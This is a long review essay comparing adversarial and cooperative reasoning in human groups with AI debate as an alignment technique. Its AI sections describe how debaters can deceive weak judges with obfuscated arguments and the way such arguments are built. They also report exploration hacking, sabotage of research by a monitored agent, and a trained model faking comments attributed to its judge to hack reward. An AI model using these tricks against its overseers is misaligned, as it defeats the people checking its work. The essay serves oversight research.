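This is more useful to most families than the refutation of the debt theory. An opponent might have used Daniel's childhood as a counterexample, but would have had no reason to ask what Ruth was afraid of. However, Ruth and Daniel haven't tested their agreement on any other case. Suppose a man has kind, rather dull parents and simply prefers to live abroad. Ruth would say he is failing in his duty, and Daniel would say he is only being less generous than he could be. They could both accept the phrase "strong reasons" without answering the question they started with.

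In a community that met Longino's conditions, both results would be public and other people would respond to them. A woman with three brothers might object that everyone has been discussing what "a child" owes, when in her family the work fell to her, the only daughter. An eighty-year-old man might say he would much rather pay a stranger to wash him than ask his son. The defender, her opponent, Ruth and Daniel had all pictured one child looking after one parent in person. The defender would then have to explain how brothers and sisters divide a debt, and Ruth and Daniel would have to say whether a brother who only sends money has done his share. Someone would probably also raise the case of the man abroad, since critics in this community can still use counterexamples.

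The community ends up with a better question and a clearer idea of what each answer has to explain, but it may not settle on an answer. Several accounts could meet its standards, and someone whose father is ill can't wait for the community to choose between them. The result also depends on who takes part. If everyone in the group had loving parents, Daniel's case might never come up.

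## Do opposed roles help human groups find the truth?

In a formal debate, the speakers disagree, argue for assigned sides and want to win. These features don't have to go together. Colleagues can disagree without wanting to beat each other, and a devil's advocate may argue for a view she doesn't hold. The more useful experiments change only one or two of these features. An experiment that compared a debate with a friendly chat would change all three, so it couldn't show which one made the difference.

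### Judging other people's arguments

In "Why Do Humans Reason?" (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, rather than for thinking alone. Someone who wants to convince others looks for reasons that support her view. She can settle for weak ones, because her listeners will object if they need better ones. She has to be stricter when she listens, or others will mislead her. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, and more demanding when they evaluate arguments from someone who disagrees.

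In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested whether people judge their own arguments more critically when they think someone else made them. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. They then saw answers and explanations that supposedly came from someone else, but one was their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had just given, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

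Results on a logic puzzle also fit the theory. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards need to be turned over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose just the E, or the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that about 9% of students working alone solved a puzzle of this kind, compared with about 75% of groups of five or six.

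This partly favours opposition. The puzzle asks people to look for a counterexample, which they do badly alone and much better in groups. If Mercier and Sperber are right, Heath's habit of defending his own views and leaving the criticism to his colleagues is a sensible division of labour, provided that some of them disagree with him.

But nobody gave these students sides or told them to win. A student who had chosen the 4 could drop it as soon as someone explained the mistake, whereas a debater has to keep defending it, so only the audience can benefit from the explanation. People also recognise the puzzle's answer once they hear the reason for it, which rarely happens in philosophy.

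### When each person has part of the evidence

Psychologists have studied disagreement more directly with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group has all the information it needs to find the best option but no single member does. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when it was scattered among them. Of the groups set up to disagree, 12% succeeded, compared with 24% of those set up to agree, though Stasser and Titus had expected groups to do better when their members began with different preferences.

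Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, studied 135 groups of three students. Each group had to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student knew only three of C's good points and two of each rival's bad points, so C looked worse than the rest. Each student privately chose a candidate before the researchers put them into groups.

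When all three students favoured the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the right one, C. When all three favoured wrong candidates but disagreed about which, 12 of 46 groups chose C (26%). When one student already favoured C, 26 of 42 groups did (62%). Whether a group had one dissenter or three different opinions made no difference to its success.

The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for the groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54%. Members of one group that agreed didn't mention any information. They compared preferences, saw that they matched and chose the wrong candidate.

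Disagreement seemed to help even when everyone was wrong at first. If it did, a group that silences a mistaken dissenter may also lose the discussion she would have started. The evidence is fairly thin, because few groups succeeded without someone who favoured C, and the 1985 experiment found no such benefit. Researchers also couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random, since the groups depended on the students' preferences.

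Schulz-Hardt and colleagues varied disagreement within groups but left out the other two features of a debate, assigned positions and a reward for defeating the other side. The students held their own opinions, had to reach a unanimous decision, and could win a music voucher only if the whole group was right.

Disagreement looks less helpful in ordinary workplaces. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* combines many studies of conflict and performance in teams. Its *Online Appendix* reports correlations with performance of −0.09 for conflict about the work and −0.28 for personal conflict. Conflict may not have caused the worse performance, since people in a failing team have more to argue about. But the correlations are a reason not to assume that a team will work better if its members disagree more, particularly if the disagreements become personal.

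### Can someone play the dissenter?

A group whose members all agree could appoint someone to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has spent years comparing such devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagree with the group.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with people whose contributions the experimenters had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. A third either agreed too or argued for a high award. When she dissented, the experimenters presented her either as giving her true opinion or as playing devil's advocate at their request, and she used the same arguments in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and researchers sorted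 these thoughts into the participants' own ideas and paraphrases of what they had read.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. In a new experiment, some participants knew that the advocate agreed with the position she had to defend, some knew that she disagreed with it, and others didn't know her real opinion. A sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of these advocates did. Being told to argue a position seems to make a dissenter less effective even if she holds it.

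In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that this is because people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Changing a sincere dissenter's mind achieves something, but a devil's advocate will keep to her part whatever anyone says.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real and assigned dissent among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups contained a real disagreement, and some used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was better than a devil's advocate at stopping groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

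Assigned critics can still be useful. According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, reviews of earlier research found that groups make better decisions when they use a devil's advocate or have members argue for opposing plans. Some of the improvement may come from the structure these techniques give the discussion. If a group can't find a sincere dissenter, an appointed one is probably better than none, but she shouldn't be expected to help as much.

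### Assigned sides without a winner

David Johnson and Roger Johnson, two education researchers at the University of Minnesota, kept the assigned sides and removed the contest. They call their method constructive controversy. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, illustrate it with a history class on whether civil disobedience is good or bad for a democracy. Students work in groups of four, with two assigned to each side:

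1. Each pair researches its side and prepares the best case for it.
2. Each pair presents its case while the other pair takes notes.
3. The pairs argue, attack each other's evidence and answer objections.
4. They switch sides and present the best case for the position they have just been attacking.
5. They stop arguing for either side and write a joint report on what the evidence supports.

The third step is as adversarial as most philosophy seminars. But nobody wins, and everyone takes a test on both positions at the end, so students have a reason to understand their opponents' position.

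Johnson and colleagues combined the available studies and compared this method with three others. Students who used it achieved more than students in a debate, where a judge decided who had presented best (an effect size of 0.40). The advantage was larger over groups that avoided disagreement and compromised quickly (0.68) and over students who worked alone (0.87). If these effect sizes are in standard deviations, as is usual, 0.40 means that the average student in a controversy did better than about two thirds of the students in debates.

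These students learned more by arguing than by avoiding an argument, and even more when the argument wasn't a contest. This result probably best supports a compromise between Moulton and her critics. However, Johnson and colleagues developed the method they were evaluating, and it differs from a debate in several ways, so switching sides or writing the report may have helped more than not having a winner. Achievement here also means only how well students learned the subject, and a student can know both sides of the civil disobedience question thoroughly without being any closer to the right answer.

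### Arguing to win and arguing to learn

The effect of trying to win is easier to isolate. For *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*, Fisher, Knobe and colleagues recruited 130 people online and paired those who disagreed about topics such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Each pair discussed three topics in a private chat room for four minutes each. The researchers told some pairs that the exchange was highly competitive and that their task was to outperform the other person. They told the other pairs that it was highly cooperative and that they should learn as much as they could. Everyone disagreed with their partner and argued for their own opinion, so neither disagreement nor assigned roles can explain any difference between the two groups.

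After each discussion, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that, since people hold opposite views on the issue, at least one side must be wrong. The competitive group averaged 4.24 and the cooperative group 3.39. Other people, who rated the same topics without discussing them, averaged 4.44. So trying to learn seems to have made people less inclined to think the question had a single right answer, while trying to win seems to have had little effect.

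The difference was smaller but still appeared when people prepared for a discussion that never took place. In that experiment, those preparing to cooperate were as confident in their own views as those preparing to compete. The difference also persisted when Fisher and colleagues asked directly whether there was an objectively true answer, which makes it less likely that the cooperative participants were just too polite to call anyone wrong. Asking people to answer questions from an opponent's point of view had no effect.

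Fisher and colleagues measured what people believed about truth, not whether they found it. The effect could be harmful if people who think that both sides may be right stop looking for an answer. But it could help, because earlier research found that people who see a moral question as objective are less willing to change their minds about it. Fisher and colleagues also mention unpublished work by two of them in which people who argued to win sought out more knowledgeable partners and produced better arguments.

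### A test of two theories of consciousness

Most of these tasks had a known answer, so researchers could tell whether a group had solved the card puzzle, chosen the right pilot or learned the course material. When they used open questions on topics such as compensation or abortion, they measured people's thoughts, solutions or opinions instead. None of the experiments shows whether opposition brings people closer to the truth on a conceptual question.

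An adversarial collaboration on consciousness comes nearer to testing this, although it is a single case with nothing to compare it to. Scientists can measure brain activity, but they have no agreed way to tell which activity amounts to having an experience. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network lies mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is especially important for this.

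Leading supporters of integrated information theory, including Giulio Tononi, and of global neuronal workspace theory, including Stanislas Dehaene, worked with researchers who favoured neither. They agreed on the experiment, the predictions, what would count as passing or failing and how to interpret each outcome. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, and its authors include members of both camps. Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

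Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the results in *Nature*. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and one and a half seconds, and recorded their brain activity with scanners or, in epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside the skull. They tested three predictions:

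- **Where the brain holds the content of an experience.** From activity at the back of the brain, the researchers could tell whether someone was looking at a face or an object, and which way a face was turned. From the prefrontal cortex they could tell a face from an object, but they found little or no sign of which way it was turned. This was a problem for the workspace theory, because participants plainly saw the direction.
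- **How an experience lasts.** Supporters of integrated information expected activity at the back to continue for as long as the picture was visible, and in some places it did. Supporters of the workspace expected a burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. Many electrodes there recorded the first burst, but in the main analysis none of the 655 recorded both.
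- **Which areas work together.** Supporters of integrated information expected lasting synchrony between areas at the back, and the researchers didn't find it. The measure they had agreed on in advance didn't support the workspace theory either, although another measure, which they tried afterwards, did.

Each camp therefore failed a test it had accepted in advance. This is an achievement, because it is harder to dismiss a test you helped to design. But neither camp had to give up its theory. The researchers couldn't directly test either theory's central claim, so they tested what each theory's supporters said about particular parts of the brain. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, a theorist can change those details and keep the rest. Moulton said much the same about philosophers, who can lose an argument and keep the system of ideas it belonged to.

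The two camps also disagreed about the measurements. Supporters of integrated information theory objected that the researchers had chosen electrodes for the synchrony test more loosely than the plan allowed, and so included areas that may have little to do with consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues note that in one analysis only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most for this test, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Nobody had agreed on a formula for combining results from different methods or deciding how much a failed prediction should count against a theory.

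Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict. They published each camp's interpretation alongside their own and invited readers to weigh the evidence. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data, and the study's more important lesson is about the measurements rather than the theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in mice and non-human primates, and Tononi is again among the authors.

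In the collaboration, the camps still disagreed, and presumably each still wanted to be right, but others did the testing. Philosophers could copy some of this by agreeing in advance which objections would count against a view and letting someone else judge whether a reply succeeds. The experiment would be harder to copy. In the dispute about the painted barns, for example, both sides already know every fact about what the man saw but still disagree about whether he knows that he is looking at a barn.

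## How does AI debate work, and why does it use opponents?

Most people in the experiments on human groups had little reason to deceive anyone. Irving and colleagues designed AI debate for speakers that might.

### The rules of the game

The two AI systems in a debate are usually called Alice and Bob. Nobody assigns them sides, so they may give the same answer. After a fixed number of short statements, the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Each system is trained to win as often as it can.

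People need the debates only for training. Afterwards they can ask a system for its opening answer without running the rest of the debate. To save human time, another AI model can learn to predict the judge's decisions and replace the judge in most debates.

In one example, a person asks two AI debaters where to go on vacation and judges their answers. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge might already favor Bob's answer because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater gives up because it doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. A judge who decided earlier could have been confident in the wrong answer.

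Irving and colleagues' central hypothesis is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They illustrate it with a game in which two players can see a photograph of a cat and the judge can't. One player has to claim that the photograph shows a dog. Both players may say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. The honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar answers that it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that if it were grass, there should also be green above or below the rectangle, so the liar has to invent another explanation. When people played informally, lying was extremely difficult once everyone knew the game.

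Lying is harder than describing the picture honestly, because a liar has to invent facts that fit the rest of it. But both players can see the picture, and checking a pixel settles their dispute. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could easily believe debate works for pictures of cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

### Why the judge can check a single path

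Suppose Alice says that a bridge can carry heavy lorries, and supports this with a small tree of claims:

- The bridge can carry heavy lorries.
  - The design is strong enough.
    - The engineers assumed the right weight for a lorry.
    - Their calculations are correct.
  - The builders followed the design.
    - They used the specified steel.
    - Every weld passed inspection.

Alice's conclusion depends on all the claims below it. A real argument might contain thousands, far too many for the judge to check, so Bob attacks the weakest one. If he knows that a weld failed, he disputes the claim that the builders followed the design, then the claim that every weld passed, and finally names weld 14. The judge only has to look up weld 14 in the inspection report. Alice loses if it failed and Bob loses if it passed, so he has a reason to choose carefully.

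One path can therefore be evidence about the whole tree, provided that Bob is good at finding weak claims. If he could have attacked any claim and this was the best target, the rest of the argument is probably sound. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur who can't evaluate the moves can still see which of two professionals wins and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

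This is also why a debater may not switch arguments halfway through. If Alice could respond to the failed weld with a new argument, the judge might have to hear every argument she could think of. A small test with handwritten digits supports the rule. Computer players revealed six pixels to a weak image classifier, and the honest player won about 89% of games when the liar had to name a digit in advance, compared with 74% when the liar could change its answer.

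### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem in complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time. Roughly, this means the program may take more time on longer questions, but not astronomically more.

On its own, such a judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If one AI system shows it a proposed answer, it can also handle the class NP, where answers may be hard to find but are easy to check, as in a sudoku. If two systems debate and both play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

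Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge has time to test one number but not all of them. So Alice has to say how many of her primes are below 500,000, which also determines how many are above it. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these two figures must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that range in half in the same way, and Bob chooses again. After about twenty divisions only one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

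The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that having a judge far weaker than the debaters doesn't necessarily limit what debate can achieve.

They are less confident about informal reasoning. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still check a short logical step about functors, but people routinely use complex concepts in ways that nobody has reduced to rules. Many judgments also depend on weighing several kinds of evidence together, while a debate follows one line of argument. Alice can summarise all the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of the summary. This works when the parts combine as simply as numbers in a sum, but it may not work otherwise, and philosophical considerations rarely combine that simply.

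### Obfuscated arguments

In the bridge and prime-number examples, Bob knew where the mistake was. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what can happen when the opponent doesn't. They organised debates between people on physics questions, with human judges, and changed the rules to fix problems as they came up. For example, dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words by deciding later what they had meant. With AI systems, cross-examination could prevent this, because the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what was said afterwards.

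Barnes and Christiano found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,000 steps that must all be true, but one is false. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong but doesn't know which step is false. If he challenges one at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge checks a true step and Alice wins. Even if Bob picks a step at random in each of 1,000 debates, there is about a 37% chance that he never finds the false one.

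The judge can't just believe Bob when he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument and get a true conclusion rejected. But if the judge ignores the complaint, she will accept false conclusions when Bob is right. Checking all 1,000 steps would solve the problem, but then the debate would serve no purpose.

Bob can know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument fails. For example, computers can quickly test whether a number is prime without finding its factors. If Alice claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime, she can divide all the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that none contains a factor. Bob can run the test and learn that at least one of these claims is false. He would have to factor the number to find out which, and a widely used form of encryption depends on nobody being able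 to do that. Human experts can be in a similar position when they recognise a wrong answer from long experience.

Barnes and Christiano also explain how to construct an obfuscated argument without knowing the truth. The debater supports her answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. She then supports that claim the same way, and so on. In the end, either she is defending something true or she has enough false premises to defend almost anything.

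They conclude that people can rely on debate only when an argument is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim she thinks Bob has rated too high or too low, and says which. The debate continues from that claim until the judge can decide one directly. In each round, Alice earns points in proportion to the error she exposes, but only if she was right about its direction.

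Suppose Alice divides her false argument into ten parts, each part into ten smaller ones, and each of those into ten steps. Bob rejects her conclusion but gives each of the ten parts a 90% chance of being true, because the mistake is in one of them and he doesn't know which. Alice doesn't know either, so she can't reliably exploit his estimates. By the same reasoning, he gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance. If the judge confirms a step, Bob's estimate was off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice earns almost nothing.

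An honest Alice can still win. If Bob gives a low estimate to a claim she knows is true, she pursues that claim until his estimates contradict each other or the judge contradicts him. The available reward grows with each round, so what she wins at that point outweighs any points she lost earlier.

The guarantee assumes that the AI system can answer all the smaller claims in an honest argument correctly, and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about those claims can't change the conclusion much. For example, Alice might argue that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds of them did. This conclusion is stable because it would be wrong only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were mistaken. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps is unstable, because a doubt of 0.1% about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is false.

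If the only honest argument for a true conclusion is unstable, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safe because the protocol loses useful answers but doesn't reward false ones. Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure the right result in any particular debate. The theory is still developing, and three of the researchers found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

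In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposed a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with odds that depend on how the parts combine.

Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts must then fail to support her, so checking one of them at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie. If she claims 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper could overturn her majority, and Bob can win by objecting. When claims rest on further claims, the chance of catching a lie falls. At three levels it may be only 1 in 64, so people have to repeat the debate many times. But the guarantee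 now covers each question separately, and each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. The paper also proves that, for problems of this kind, no protocol limited to asking people questions and receiving their answers can do substantially better.

Both protocols seem poorly suited to general philosophical claims. A definition of knowledge has to be right about every case, so a single counterexample, such as the stopped clock, can refute it. If Alice defended a true definition case by case, Bob could object that her argument was too sensitive. She could more easily defend the weaker claim that the definition fits most of our judgments.

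### Why the systems compete

Irving and colleagues use an opponent because an AI system may be dishonest, and a rival that wins by exposing its lies has a reason to look for them. They admit that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, so they considered a gentler version that rewards both systems when both are honest. But nobody has an independent way to recognise honesty, so the systems could tell consistent lies and both be rewarded. If only one can win, each system gains by exposing the other's lies.

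This is a claim about incentives, not about how sincere people reason best. A company hires outside auditors because its accountants might cheat, and it can do so without believing that suspicion makes them better at accounting. If people knew that two AI systems were sincere, this reason for making them compete would disappear. Irving and colleagues also remark that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and that human thought is often not adversarial enough. But the incentive argument doesn't depend on that remark, and it could succeed even if Moulton is right about philosophers.

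The incentive works only if the opponents are about equally capable, because a much stronger system could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Developers can match their abilities by using the same model for both sides, but the two sides will then presumably share many blind spots. The incentive also depends on the judge, because a debater gains nothing by exposing a flaw that the judge can't recognize as one.

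### What else has to be true

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a company would have to show before it could rely on debate. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't do serious harm where its owners plan to use it. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside the company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The company would have to defend four claims:

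1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers, with few exceptions.
3. The agent stays about as reliable in use, because its training continues.
4. The remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster.

An agent might fail to learn the game because of exploration hacking, where it avoids certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, it might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Rewarding a rival for exposing lies achieves little if the rival avoids earning the reward. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting exploration hacking but don't yet know how to rule it out.

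Even if both systems play well, the judges may be biased. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones won't. Researchers can check judges' decisions against known answers in mathematics, though people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest things to secure.

Some truths may also be impossible to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project isn't worth pursuing. A debater may get away with a false conclusion by using a word in different senses in different branches of the argument, because the judge sees only the end of one branch. Philosophers often accuse each other of this, which they call equivocation. Cross-examination could expose it, but prover-estimator debate has none.

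Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this line of research for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use safety cases to consider hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers have mostly used them to justify a system once it exists.

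The sketch would also cover very little philosophy. It includes conceptual questions about AI research but excludes questions that involve value judgments. Buhl and colleagues also chose a domain where they expect people to have fewer systematic biases.

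## Do AI systems reach the truth more often by debating or by cooperating?

Most experiments on AI debate use questions with known answers and measure how often the judge is right. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer with no opponent.

From 2022 to 2024, debate helped mainly when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues review this work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In the first experiments, people debated questions about long stories for one or two turns, and their judges became no more accurate. Later, debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. It then helped with other AI debaters too, as long as the judge couldn't read the story. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the results were mixed.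 *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training AI systems to win debates about stories raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while training an AI to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain. A judge who can't read a story needs someone to quote it, so much of the benefit may have come from the quotations rather than from opponents exposing bad reasoning.

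### Human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, tested debate without a hidden text. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The human judges were 507 non-experts, divided among five conditions. They chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again.

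In one pair of statements about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, one debater said the policy restricted an existing market, and the other said it focused on exploratory research. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

People who read a debate went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.028). People who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. These results are encouraging for debate, but judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 92 people. They also started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may just be a return towards the average. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which chance could easily produce in groups this small.

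Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related topics. They asked another group about a different claim on the same subject as the debate, and 58.4% answered correctly, compared with 50.6% beforehand. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 1.0, which gives no real evidence of improvement. They also point out that this group ended up about as accurate as the people who answered the question they had read about. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so it is compatible with both full transfer and none.

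Debate helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suspect that the larger models already knew most of the relevant facts, so they learned little from a debate, while the smaller ones were worse at evaluating the arguments. This is a problem for the original proposal, in which an AI model replaces the human judge in most debates.

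### A critic who is free to agree

AI judges did better in an experiment with looser rules. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one AI system propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second system, the critic, decided whether to agree with the solution. Both then argued for their positions, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct.

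*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three of them, the judge was more accurate with a critic than with consultancy, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. Accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points in both logic pairings and by 7.6 in one programming pairing. The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairings. The researchers later added three mathematics pairings, and accuracy rose by 2.5 points in one and 5 in another.

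The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, judges did much less checking after a critic gave its objections. Even judges that benefited relied heavily on the critic. In one pairing, the judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it caught, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues admit that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

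Debate can also beat consultancy without being more useful to the judge than the solution alone. In one of the mathematics pairings, the judge scored 0.746 after a debate, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.682 after the system that wrote the solution had defended it. But the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so debate only made up for the harm that one-sided advocacy had done. With the strongest models, however, the judge scored clearly higher with the critic than with the solution alone.

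A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and it made no measurable difference whether the two systems then rebutted each other. A reader objected that this sounded like a grader with some extra help rather than adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version isn't adversarial. Their results are good evidence for having a second system check an answer, but not for telling that system to oppose the answer.

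### Training with an opponent

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, but most experiments have only had already-trained models argue. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained models through debate to find out whether an opponent prevents reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

The researchers trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the version without a debate, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the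 right answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, Alice learned to cheat by inserting comments falsely attributed to the judge or to Bob. By 60% of the way through training, she did this in almost every solution. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. When Bob took part as the critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and Alice's accuracy held up.

Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half the gap. A two-point difference over seven training runs is small. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse later in training, because on questions without known answers nobody could tell when to stop.

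In early trials, Bob also learned to cheat by writing longer and longer critiques, which impressed the judge, and he soon won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit him to 150 words. They think debate training will probably end in this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players, but they acknowledge that a word limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

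Bob's instructions had little effect in the end. In most runs, the researchers called him an "Honest Broker", told him that his first duty was to the truth, and asked him to confirm correct solutions. In another run, they asked him for the strongest evidence against Alice. Early in training he often conceded, but later he rarely did, and both versions of Bob learned the same nitpicking because he earned points only when the judge rejected Alice's answer. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she obeyed at first but ended up solving the problems correctly because that was how she won.

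In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever it was. Bob learned to do this only slowly, although in a separate test he learned to recognise correct solutions fairly well. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent or too hard to change for Bob to learn from them, in which case even a perfectly honest critic would have struggled.

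Kenton and colleagues compare their results with another 2026 experiment, in which Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics. The solutions became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the exploitation of the judge got worse. The comparison isn't clean, because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve from the start. Both experiments suggest that an opponent can make a system's answers more accurate, but whether it also protects the judge seems to depend on how the debate is set up.

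### How disagreement resolution works

Jiang and colleagues would remove the contest altogether. In their protocol, two AI systems, called consultants, answer the same question independently and give their reasons. If they disagree, they discuss the question for up to five turns:

1. Each consultant reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the disputed premise or step on which the disagreement turns.
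2. Each one reconsiders how confident it is in the two answers, and either keeps its own or adopts the other's.
3. Each one writes a new argument.
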